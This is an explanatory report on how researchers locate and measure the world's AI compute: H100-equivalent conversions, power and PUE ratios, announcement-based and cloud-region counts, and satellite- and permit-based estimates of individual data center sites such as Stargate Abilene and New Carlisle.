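# Mapping where the world's AI compute is physically located

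## What counts as AI compute, and how is it measured?

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips specialized for artificial intelligence. Companies use these chips to train AI models and run them for customers. They install them by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers, large buildings with heavy power supplies and their own cooling. Mapping AI compute means finding those buildings and working out how much capacity each one holds. No public register lists them, so researchers estimate locations and capacity from company announcements, satellite images, permits, requests for grid connections, market reports and chip sales.

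A map of AI compute is immediately useful to grid planners. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, the biggest sites have enough power for a mid-sized city such as San Diego, and one regional network has to carry that load. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) compares data center locations with regional generating capacity for this reason. Location also determines which local failures can take compute offline, and S&P Global, a financial data company, warns that such disruptions can cascade from one sector to another. Export controls give governments another reason to care where chips end up. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes one Nvidia chip, the H20, as a downgraded model made specifically to stay under the US thresholds. Many governments also want compute on their own soil. The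 EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and localization, according to Tech Policy Press.

Much of the information exists, but it is fragmented. Published records rarely specify whether a data center mainly serves AI or ordinary cloud computing, streaming and web hosting, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026). Expansion plans are scattered across local planning files, permit applications and press releases. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) describes precise capacity figures by country as very hard to obtain, even for Europe. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that some governments deliberately understate their computing projects, especially supercomputers.

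### From chip to site

An AI chip is a processor built or adapted for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit), a Google TPU, an Amazon Trainium or a Huawei Ascend. Chips sit in servers, which sit in racks. A GPU cluster is a set of AI chips at one site, networked to work together. One building can hold tens of thousands of chips, and several buildings on neighboring plots make up a campus.

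Most of the figures below are for whole AI data centers, whose boundaries are a matter of convention. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other, run AI chips, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings don't have to share a network, and there is no hard limit on distance, though the rule of thumb is less than 10 km apart.

OpenAI's Stargate program has an operating campus at Abilene, Texas, and another under construction about 20 km away in Shackelford County, just beyond that distance. Epoch AI gives the second campus its own entry, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, although Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI is the user at both. Epoch AI also reports that the developer Crusoe has partnered with Microsoft on a 900 MW site right beside the Abilene campus. The Abilene entry leaves out that capacity, although a literal reading of "shared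 facility operator" might join the two. A computing system can also span several sites. Project Rainier, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, spreads over three states, according to *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025).

Not every building on a data center campus counts toward its AI compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI learned from an industry expert that one building at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was not for AI and that five others did not hold the AI chips it had assumed. Removing them cut the site's projected compute by about a sixth, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

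### Chips, operations and H100-equivalents

Chip counts are easy to misread because sources count different units. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Blackwell shipments at 6 million GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database halves that to 3 million, because Huang was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each GPU package separately. The name GB200 is also ambiguous. It refers to a "superchip" containing two GPUs, but people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. When Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, relayed a report in 2025 that Abilene would receive 64,000 GB200s, the number could have meant either 64,000 or 128,000 GPUs.

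Even an accurate chip count is a poor guide to capacity, because chips differ so much in speed. Analysts therefore use peak operations per second, the number of elementary calculations a chip can perform each second at full speed. This figure depends on the number format, since chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database uses 8-bit formats, in which each number takes up eight binary digits, because Epoch AI believes most leading models are now trained in them. Data sheets often list a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, where the chip can skip zeros in a regular pattern. Epoch AI halves those figures because they don't apply to other calculations.

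The total then becomes a number of H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most common in 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, hence 1,979 trillion, or 1.979 × 10^15, without. The conversion is:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* lists Amazon's Trainium2 chip at 1,299 trillion such operations per second, or 0.66 H100e. NVIDIA's specification sheet rates a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs at 720,000 trillion. Dividing by 72, then halving because the rating assumes sparsity, gives 5,000 trillion per GPU, or about 2.5 H100e.

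H100e is based on chips' rated performance, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. It misses some differences between chips entirely. The rack NVIDIA builds around its newer B300 GPU has the same 8-bit rating as the GB200 rack, so the upgrade adds nothing in H100e. In a 4-bit format, which suits running trained models, the newer rack is 50% faster. US export controls use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the number format in bits. Halving the format's length usually doubles peak speed, so the two measures mostly rank chips alike.

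### Power and energy

Many sources give megawatts instead of chips, and a site's megawatt figure depends on which equipment it includes. Epoch AI has worked out the ratios for GB200 hardware at peak operation. A server needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, because it also contains ordinary processors and internal connections. Network switches and management machines add 14% to server power, which gives IT power, the capacity available to all the computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and conversion losses add 40% to IT power, which gives facility power. The whole facility therefore needs 2.44 times the power of its GPUs, which account for about 41% of the total. The ratios differ for other hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide to its older cluster database gives a ratio of IT power to chip power of 1.82 for H100 servers, compared with 1.74 for GB200 servers.

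Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power used by its IT equipment. Operators normally report it as a ratio of energy over a period, and Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. The size of a site depends instead on peak PUE, the ratio of facility capacity to IT capacity, which tends to be somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Amazon that run their own very large data centers, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence from the site suggests another value.

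Confusing IT power with facility power produces errors of 20 to 50%. With two buildings running in early 2026, Abilene had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, and a news report could have used either figure. One Epoch AI page lists Shackelford at a projected 1,400 MW and another lists it at 2 GW. The second figure is probably facility power, since multiplying 1,400 MW by Abilene's ratio of about 1.4 gives 1,960 MW.

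Data centers typically use less electricity than their capacity would allow. In late November 2026, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Such sites typically draw 60 to 80% of capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, they would use roughly 107 to 143 terawatt-hours (TWh) over a full year, compared with 179 TWh at constant full load. Xie and colleagues make the same conversion site by site. They multiply power by the 8,760 hours in a year, a load factor, a factor for the project's development stage and a ramp for new sites that are still filling up. Where the power figure covers only IT equipment, they also apply the PUE. Their 13.8 GW of AI capacity in 2024 used an estimated 57.2 TWh, less than half of what it would have used at constant full load. Their definition is also broader than Epoch AI's because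 it includes mixed-use sites and sites whose infrastructure merely resembles that of known AI facilities.

### Two sites compared

Ranking data centers by power can give a different order than ranking them by compute. In Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026, the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a quarter more IT power than Stargate Abilene but a fifth less compute.

| | New Carlisle | Stargate Abilene |
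|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,037 MW | 824 MW |
| AI compute | 818,000 H100e | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Compute per MW of IT power | 789 H100e | 1,237 H100e |
| Main chips | Amazon Trainium2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Compute per chip | 0.66 H100e | 2.5 H100e |
| IT power per chip, with its share of servers and network | about 0.9 kW | about 2.0 kW |

Abilene gets 57% more compute per megawatt because each of its Nvidia GPUs performs almost four times as many operations as a Trainium2 while using a little over twice the power.

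Compute per MW varies between buildings at New Carlisle. In the timeline in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, buildings 1 to 16 have about 754 H100e per MW, while buildings 17 and 18 add 132,000 H100e on 127 MW, or about 1,040 per MW. That is nearly the density Epoch AI projects for later buildings with the newer Trainium3. The site's description names only Trainium2, but the higher density suggests that Epoch AI already counts the two latest buildings as Trainium3.

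These densities are partly assumptions. When a chip count is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers one from the IT power and the likely chip type, so compute per megawatt is an input to the estimate. Outside figures give some support to the estimates for both sites. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud division said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, and Epoch AI's figure for the first seven buildings works out to about 460,000. For Abilene, Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six buildings had 618 MW, which matches the 103 MW per building that Crusoe reported earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, an IT power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A lead of 213 MW is well within that margin. The gap in efficiency between the chips is much more certain, because it follows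 largely from published specifications.

Better chips also explain why compute is growing faster than power. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Where, whose, run by whom, for whom

A location on a map doesn't show who owns the chips, who operates the building or who uses the compute. At Abilene, these roles are split among companies. Oracle owns the chips and operates the machines, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe developed the campus. The arrangement resembles colocation, in which a landlord rents out space and power and the tenants bring their own equipment. Xie and colleagues list the site under Crusoe's name, while Epoch AI lists Oracle as owner, so adding Crusoe's compute from the first inventory to Oracle's from the second would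 count Abilene twice. The arrangement at New Carlisle is simpler, with Amazon owning the chips and Anthropic using them.

Less is known about who owns AI chips than about which country they are in, and less still about who uses them. In the Epoch AI database, all 96 records list a country, 90% name an owner of the chips and 74% name a user. The database labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative". AI companies rent much of their compute from hyperscalers, and the terms for any one building are often secret.

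A data center can fall under the jurisdiction of two governments, because a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues found that US companies operated 48% of 775 data center projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. A map based only on location would attribute all of that capacity to the host countries.

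### Operating, under construction, planned, requested

Capacity figures also need a label for the project's stage. Operating capacity is the power a site can draw now. Capacity under construction has visible building work at the site. Planned capacity appears in announcements and permits. Requested capacity appears only in an interconnection queue, the list of requests to a grid operator or utility for a connection.

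Even classifying capacity as "operating" often involves a guess. The timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts 618 of the site's 824 MW as operating because Oracle said it had delivered six buildings to the customer. It counts the last two buildings as operating from November 1, 2026, because earlier ones took about seven months to start operating from a similar stage of construction. Such estimates can be too early. In April 2026, Epoch AI pushed back the site's schedule after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running.

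Planned capacity is even less certain. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then moved the extra capacity to other locations. Epoch AI projects that New Carlisle will grow to 1,925 MW by early 2028, but one entry in its log records foundations on the expansion land in May 2026, while another records bare ground there on June 3. The ranking of sites also depends on whether planned or operating power is compared, and on the date. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is the largest by planned size, with 2,263 MW due in 2028. New Carlisle had the most operating IT power in the version of November 6, 2026, but by the end of that month Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, had passed it with 1,246 MW.

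### Adding up and dividing down

Researchers can add up the compute at known sites, which ties every megawatt to a location but leaves out sites nobody has found. They can also start with a world or national total, such as the number of chips sold or the electricity that data centers use, and divide it among places. This total is more complete, but dividing it requires assumptions about where buyers put their chips. Chip sales also run ahead of operating capacity, because Epoch AI counts chips on delivery and they may wait some time to be installed. Comparing the two kinds of estimate indicates what share of compute the known sites cover. When Epoch AI launched its database, the 13 large US sites in it held about 2.5 million H100e, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide.

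## What did the first counts, built from announcements and cloud listings, find?

The first site-by-site counts of AI compute relied on what owners chose to publish in press releases, supercomputer rankings, and lists of chips offered to cloud customers. One group listed individual machines and found that about three-quarters of their combined performance was in the United States in March 2025. A group at Oxford recorded which cloud locations offered AI chips, and in October 2023 it found more such locations in China than in the United States. The results differ so much partly because the Oxford method counts a location with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand.

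### The Top500 list

The Top500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993 and was for years the obvious source for comparing countries. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* says two national AI indexes, by Tortoise Media and Oxford Insights, drew on it. The list's results differ greatly from those of later counts. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) cites a 2023 study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, that found 32% of the listed machines in China, 25% in the United States and 21% in the European Union.

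Most company systems are missing from the list because submission is voluntary. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) explains why companies rarely submit. To enter, an owner has to run a benchmark called LINPACK, which takes up machine time and engineers that a company could use to train AI models or serve customers. Companies that want publicity can instead write a blog post that tells competitors little about their largest systems. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid US scrutiny and sanctions.

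LINPACK is also a poor test of AI performance. It measures how fast a machine solves linear equations with 64-bit numbers, whereas AI work mostly uses 16-bit or shorter formats. Microsoft's Eagle scores about 1.3 times as high on LINPACK as Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. But Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit operations.

### A dataset of AI supercomputers

Pilz and three coauthors, from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, built a dataset meant to include the company systems. They counted a set of AI chips on one campus as an AI supercomputer if, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at that time. This threshold rises as the leading system grows. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, when the leading system was Colossus, a 200,000-chip system in Memphis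 built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

To find candidate systems, the team ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. It also searched country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the names and chip counts of any systems on each page. After the team merged duplicates, about 2,500 potential systems remained, and people checked these by hand. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

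The team also used the Top500. Many entries give the number of processor cores in a machine's accelerators but not the number of chips, so the team divided the core count by the known number of cores per chip.

The resulting file had 825 entries. The team removed 99 that fell outside its definition, mostly because they were too small, and 92 that might be duplicates. It also removed 36 that might not be single sites, 15 whose existence was too uncertain and 113 that were only planned. The team calculated the country and sector shares from the remaining 470 systems, and studied growth using the 389 of them that had started operating since 2019. The "500 AI supercomputers" in the paper's summary are the systems from 2019 to 2025 before the team removed duplicates, plans and doubtful cases.

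The Top500 had become a poor guide partly because ownership shifted to companies, which have less reason than governments and universities to submit their machines. Companies' share of the recorded performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%.

### What the dataset showed about countries

In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the recorded performance and China about 15%. Pilz and colleagues recorded 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union.

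The size of the US lead depends on the number format. The US total was 4.8 times China's in 16-bit operations, which the percentages use, and 7.7 times China's in H100e, which uses 8-bit performance where a chip supports it. Moving to 8-bit nearly doubles the US total but adds only about 15% to China's. Many Chinese entries probably lack an 8-bit figure or use chips that are no faster in 8-bit.

China's share had earlier appeared much higher, rising from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling. The authors don't know whether this change was real or an artifact of thin data, since adding a single system can noticeably shift the shares. In their data, one Chinese machine, Sunway OceanLight, supplied almost a third of China's recorded performance at the end of 2021. Without it, China's share would have been about 31%. Adding Frontier, a US government machine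 that was leading the world by June 2022, would also have cut the share from 40% to about 31%.

The market research firm IDC publishes estimates of China's total AI performance, which allow a partial check. The dataset captured 12% of IDC's total at the end of 2021, close to the 14% a year earlier and the 13% a year later, so Chinese systems were not unusually well recorded at the peak. If the peak is an artifact, the more likely cause is missing systems in the United States and elsewhere. The authors could not test this because they found no comparable total for any other country. They still consider the country shares reliable overall, even though the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

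They are less confident about companies and chip types, and declined to compare them. A dataset built from announcements mostly reflects which companies make them. Their dataset included 43% of the H100 chips that Meta reportedly owned, but only 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It also included only 95,000 of Google's TPUs, though Google had probably made more than 4 million. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and benefit from publicizing successful projects, whereas Google at that time used its TPUs only in its own data centers. The search terms may have added slightly to the imbalance, because they included three Nvidia chips and no TPU.

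Outsiders also can't check the Chinese entries. According to Epoch AI, which hosts the data, the public file omits their names and links and rounds their values to one significant figure. A Chinese cluster listed at 10,000 H100e could have between 9,500 and just under 15,000. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports were later censored or replaced with malware.

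### Planned sites in later rankings

Epoch AI now labels the dataset deprecated and directs readers to its newer database of large data centers. Its documentation, *Data on GPU clusters* (2025), still offered the old file as a download in October 2026.

Adding up the whole file by country gives a strange result because it includes planned sites as well as operating ones. In a May 2025 version, Epoch AI listed a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100e, a rough estimate based on its stated power and a 2030 completion date. A rumored $200 billion Meta campus had the same value, although Epoch AI had marked it "Unlikely". Some entries also overlap. Stargate UAE, which is part of the Abu Dhabi campus, had its own row at 2.5 million H100e.

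These plans explain a ranking that TRG Datacenters, a Texas company, published in August 2025. It put the United Arab Emirates second in the world and China seventh, according to The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025). It gave the United States 39.7 million H100e and the UAE 23.1 million, according to Koetsier's *Top 10 AI Nations*. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) gives South Korea 5.1 million, exactly the figure for one planned 3 GW site in Epoch AI's table. The US total is hard to reach without counting the rumored Meta campus.

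TRG Datacenters' country totals can't represent operating chips. The company also lists 188,000 AI chips in the UAE, and each would have to match more than 120 H100s to reach the country's total, whereas one of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs matches about 2.5. The totals for the five highest-ranked countries add up to 77.5 million H100e, about five times the roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered worldwide when Epoch AI launched its newer database.

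The same numbers were still circulating in 2026. A graphic on Voronoi, a chart-sharing site, cites the Epoch AI dataset for its claim that ten countries "collectively operate" 496 major AI clusters with 79 million H100e. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* contains a subtler mistake. It gives the United States 77.6% of "global" 16-bit performance and China 10.8%, but these are shares of the total for 482 recorded clusters.

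### Which cloud regions offer AI chips

The Oxford researchers used cloud listings instead of announcements. Cloud companies group their data centers into regions, each a set of connected facilities in one area, usually named after a nearby city. Customers who rent computing power have to choose a region, and the company's website shows which chips are available there. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and recorded whether each region offered any of five Nvidia GPUs. They left out the companies' own chips, such as TPUs.

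They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of those regions, 101, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the GPUs. Seventeen countries had chips suited to training large models, which at that time meant the A100 from 2020 or the H100 from 2023. They called these countries the "Compute North". Another 13, the "Compute South", had only the V100 from 2017, which was too slow for most training but adequate for running finished models. Everywhere else was a "Compute Desert". The count treats Hong Kong separately from mainland China.

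The older chips were more widely spread. Experts the team interviewed suggested that this was because developers can send a training job to a distant data center with little loss, which lets cloud companies concentrate their best chips in a few places. A voice assistant, by contrast, needs to respond quickly, which favors hardware near its users.

A second census, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), added three European companies, bringing the total to nine providers with about 70% of the world market. It found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* places those 132 regions in 33 countries, 24 of which had training-grade chips, while The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32 countries. US companies operated 87 of the 132 regions, but only 26 of the 132 were in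 the US, so at least 61 of the American-run regions were abroad.

The two censuses are a poor guide to how AI compute changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru all had regions with GPUs, but in 2025 Brazil was the only South American country with any AI chips in the count. China's count fell from 27 regions to 22. Providers may have retired old V100s, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted, so the lower count doesn't mean that China's AI compute shrank.

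### What a count of regions leaves out

The census counts a region if it offers any of the listed chips, however few, so places with similar counts can have very different amounts of compute. In 2023, China had 27 regions and the United States had 22. In 2025, the European Union had 27, the United States 26 and China 22, but the United States had 17 times as much compute as the European Union in the dataset of AI supercomputers from that year.

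Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many GPUs each region held. They asked ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, but none would or could give a number. The experts generally agreed that US regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. The researchers concluded that chip counts would probably have strengthened the main patterns they found, including the US lead in advanced chips.

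The census also covers only hardware that the public can rent from the chosen companies. Finland had no region with GPUs in 2023, yet it hosted LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The 2025 census excluded xAI's Colossus, which accounted for almost a quarter of the US compute recorded by Pilz and colleagues, because xAI was not one of the nine providers. The method therefore cannot support a headline such as Keegan's *Just 32 countries have an AI data center* (2025).

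The OECD has since worked with the Oxford team to automate the census. Software now queries the cloud companies' systems directly and covers more chips, including TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, according to the OECD's *AI compute*. The new census counts availability zones, which are subdivisions of a region, and sorts them into four tiers by the best chip each offers. The top tier ranges from the A100 to the far faster B300. A country's total also depends on how finely companies divide their regions, since a region split into three zones counts three times.

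The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the method as reliable, transparent and inexpensive, but says its main limitation is that it doesn't measure quantities. The method works well for finding out whether a researcher in Chile can rent a training-grade chip inside the country, but badly for locating most of the world's AI compute. The automated version does not yet include Oracle, so Stargate Abilene, with about a million H100e, adds nothing to the US count.

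## How do satellite images and permits become an estimate of a site's capacity?

Owners choose what to disclose in announcements and cloud listings, but a large data center also leaves physical traces that are hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI measures that equipment in satellite images, estimates how much power the computers inside can use, and works out how many chips that power would support. Permits and company statements supply details missing from the images and are used to check the result.

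Epoch AI's database of these estimates, AI Data Centers, grew from 13 sites at its launch in November 2025 to 99 sites a year later. Epoch AI estimates that it covers a little under half of the world's AI compute. Five sites account for 28% of the database's 15.7 GW of IT power: Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Stargate Abilene, Meta's Prometheus (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW).

The 99 sites are not a representative sample. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States to cover the world more evenly. It mostly leaves out data centers that started operating before 2024, and it adds planned ones only after construction begins.

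### Finding and recognizing a site

The search for a site usually starts with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or someone else's database. Epoch AI already knew of Abilene from its older dataset of GPU clusters. The data company Aterio had reported Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas, and the New York Times had written about Amazon's data centers in Mississippi.

The text often gives only a city or county, so researchers have to search the area by eye. In Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for a large patch of freshly cleared land, found likely buildings on it, and matched them to a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for parts of Prometheus in an Ohio business park.

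From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. Backup generators are plainer boxes in rows along the sides, sometimes with exhaust stacks. A substation in the US usually looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building with cables coming out.

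AI chips need unusually heavy cooling. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs uses more than 100 kW, compared with about 10 kW for a common rack in other data centers. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Epoch AI partly avoids this problem by starting from reports that already link a site to AI, but it can easily miss sites without such reports.

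The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a guide to reading these images. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the guide is not an independent test of the method. According to the guide, a big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, substations may be indoors. The guide also describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings are too generic.

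### Dating construction

Epoch AI uses free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite to follow construction. Each pixel covers about ten meters, enough to see when land clearing starts and when a roof goes on. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a single recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand.

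Even coarse satellite images can show that a press release was too optimistic. In October 2024 Khazna, a Gulf data center company, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the UAE. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground, so that claim was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days before that report, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it had also changed its schedule, from operating by the third quarter of 2025 to finishing a first phase in December 2026.

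Estimating when a finished building starts running its chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* describes a site in Iowa where the first building had all its generators and cooling towers by the end of August 2024, but construction was continuing and almost no cars were parked outside. By February 2025, construction had stopped and the parking lot was busy. Epoch AI chose a start date between the two, in November 2024. For the second building, it assumed a similar delay of three months after the equipment was in place.

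Some signs show more directly that a building is operating. In January 2026, water vapor was rising from five of the seven cooling towers at each of the first two Council Bluffs buildings. Epoch AI took this to mean that the buildings were running close to full capacity. Epoch AI's entry *Google Pryor (North)* cites drone footage of spinning fans as confirmation that a building there was operating.

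Misdating the start of a building's operation by a couple of months can double a site's apparent capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, which shows an image of Abilene from March 24, 2026, listed four of the eight buildings as operating, with a total facility power of 0.6 GW. After Oracle's April post about 200 MW, Epoch AI moved the start dates of the third and fourth buildings to late May. According to its revised timeline, those two buildings looked complete on March 24 but had fewer cars beside them than the first two.

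### From fans to megawatts

To estimate power, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict a unit's cooling capacity from its visible features, including the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Epoch AI has separate models for cooling towers and air-cooled chillers because they remove heat differently. A cooling tower evaporates water, while an air-cooled chiller blows air over coils filled with refrigerant.

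Two formulas then turn cooling into power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system has to remove along with the heat from the computers. Cooling capacity should therefore fall between IT power and facility power. For a hyperscaler with a peak PUE of 1.2, the overhead would be between 1 and 1.2.

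Epoch AI's own demonstration is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives a total of 210.5 MW of cooling. Epoch AI compares this with a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute in a permit document. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

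144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The model's estimate for one building almost exactly matches the cooling capacity of two. The draft permit from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) lists a total flow of 144,480 gallons per minute for 14 towers, seven each at Buildings 1 and 2. Each tower has two cells, and each of the 28 cells handles 5,160 gallons per minute. One building therefore has half the total flow, or about 106 MW of cooling, and the model's estimate is twice that.

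The convention assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) on each pass. If Google's system cools it further, each gallon carries away more heat and the true capacity is higher than 106 MW. Flow alone isn't enough to determine the capacity, but the comparison no longer supports the model in the way Epoch AI presents it.

The database does not seem to contain the error. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, whereas 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW. The 79 MW figure fits the permit fairly well. If one of the seven towers is a spare, the other six provide 91 MW of cooling, enough for 79 MW of computers with an overhead factor of 1.15.

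### How large the errors are

According to Epoch AI, real cooling capacity could be as high as twice or as low as half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but it reports much smaller errors in practice. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity and found its estimates "near-perfect", but Omaha appears to be one of the two. In cases where it had a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference.

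That range probably makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data. A fairer test would use sites that were not used in the tuning.

By Epoch AI's broader figure, estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80% of cases. A site estimated at 100 MW would usually have a true capacity between about 71 and 140 MW, and we would expect about 20 of 99 sites to fall outside their ranges. Random errors partly cancel when researchers add up many sites, but a wrong assumption about one company's standard design would shift the estimates for all its buildings in the same direction.

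Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, which is less than a third of the first result.

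Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. For now, estimates for these buildings have to come from other evidence, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

### What permits add

Developers need permits from local authorities, typically for buildings, water use and air pollution, and many authorities put the documents online. Air permits are often the most useful because diesel generators and gas turbines both pollute, so developers have to describe them in some detail. In one notice, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposes to allow 44 emergency generators and 16 two-cell cooling towers at a data center. Applications can also include the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and blueprints.

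Building permits can help with dates. Epoch AI dates the start of Abilene's second building to December 24, 2025, because a Texas state filing listed that day as the completion date for four data halls. Tax abatement agreements, in which a local government lowers a developer's taxes in return for investment, can also provide information about planned construction, and Epoch AI used one for Goodnight.

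A permit may be in a name that outsiders don't recognize. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy issued its notice about the Omaha data center under the name Westwood Solutions LLC, and the description of the facility doesn't mention Google. Permits for a site's power equipment can also be in a different state from the data center. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that its gas turbines are across the border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

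Analysts estimate capacity from backup generators by multiplying the number of generators by their rated output, since operators often install enough to run the whole site. At Council Bluffs, the third building has 34 generators and 79 MW of IT power, or about 95 MW of facility power. Each generator would have to supply about 2.8 MW to cover the building's full demand, which is plausible for a large diesel unit. But some sites have far less backup than their peak demand, and Epoch AI says this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers.

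The capacity listed in a permit for an on-site power plant can differ from the power the site needs. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, found 360 MW of initial gas turbine capacity in Abilene's permit documents. That is less than a third of the power the eight buildings need, because the campus also draws on the grid. Cleanview also reports that Crusoe applied in January 2026 to build a 933 MW gas plant at Goodnight. That suggests a very large campus, but its demand could be lower than 933 MW if the plant includes spare turbines, or higher if the campus also uses grid power.

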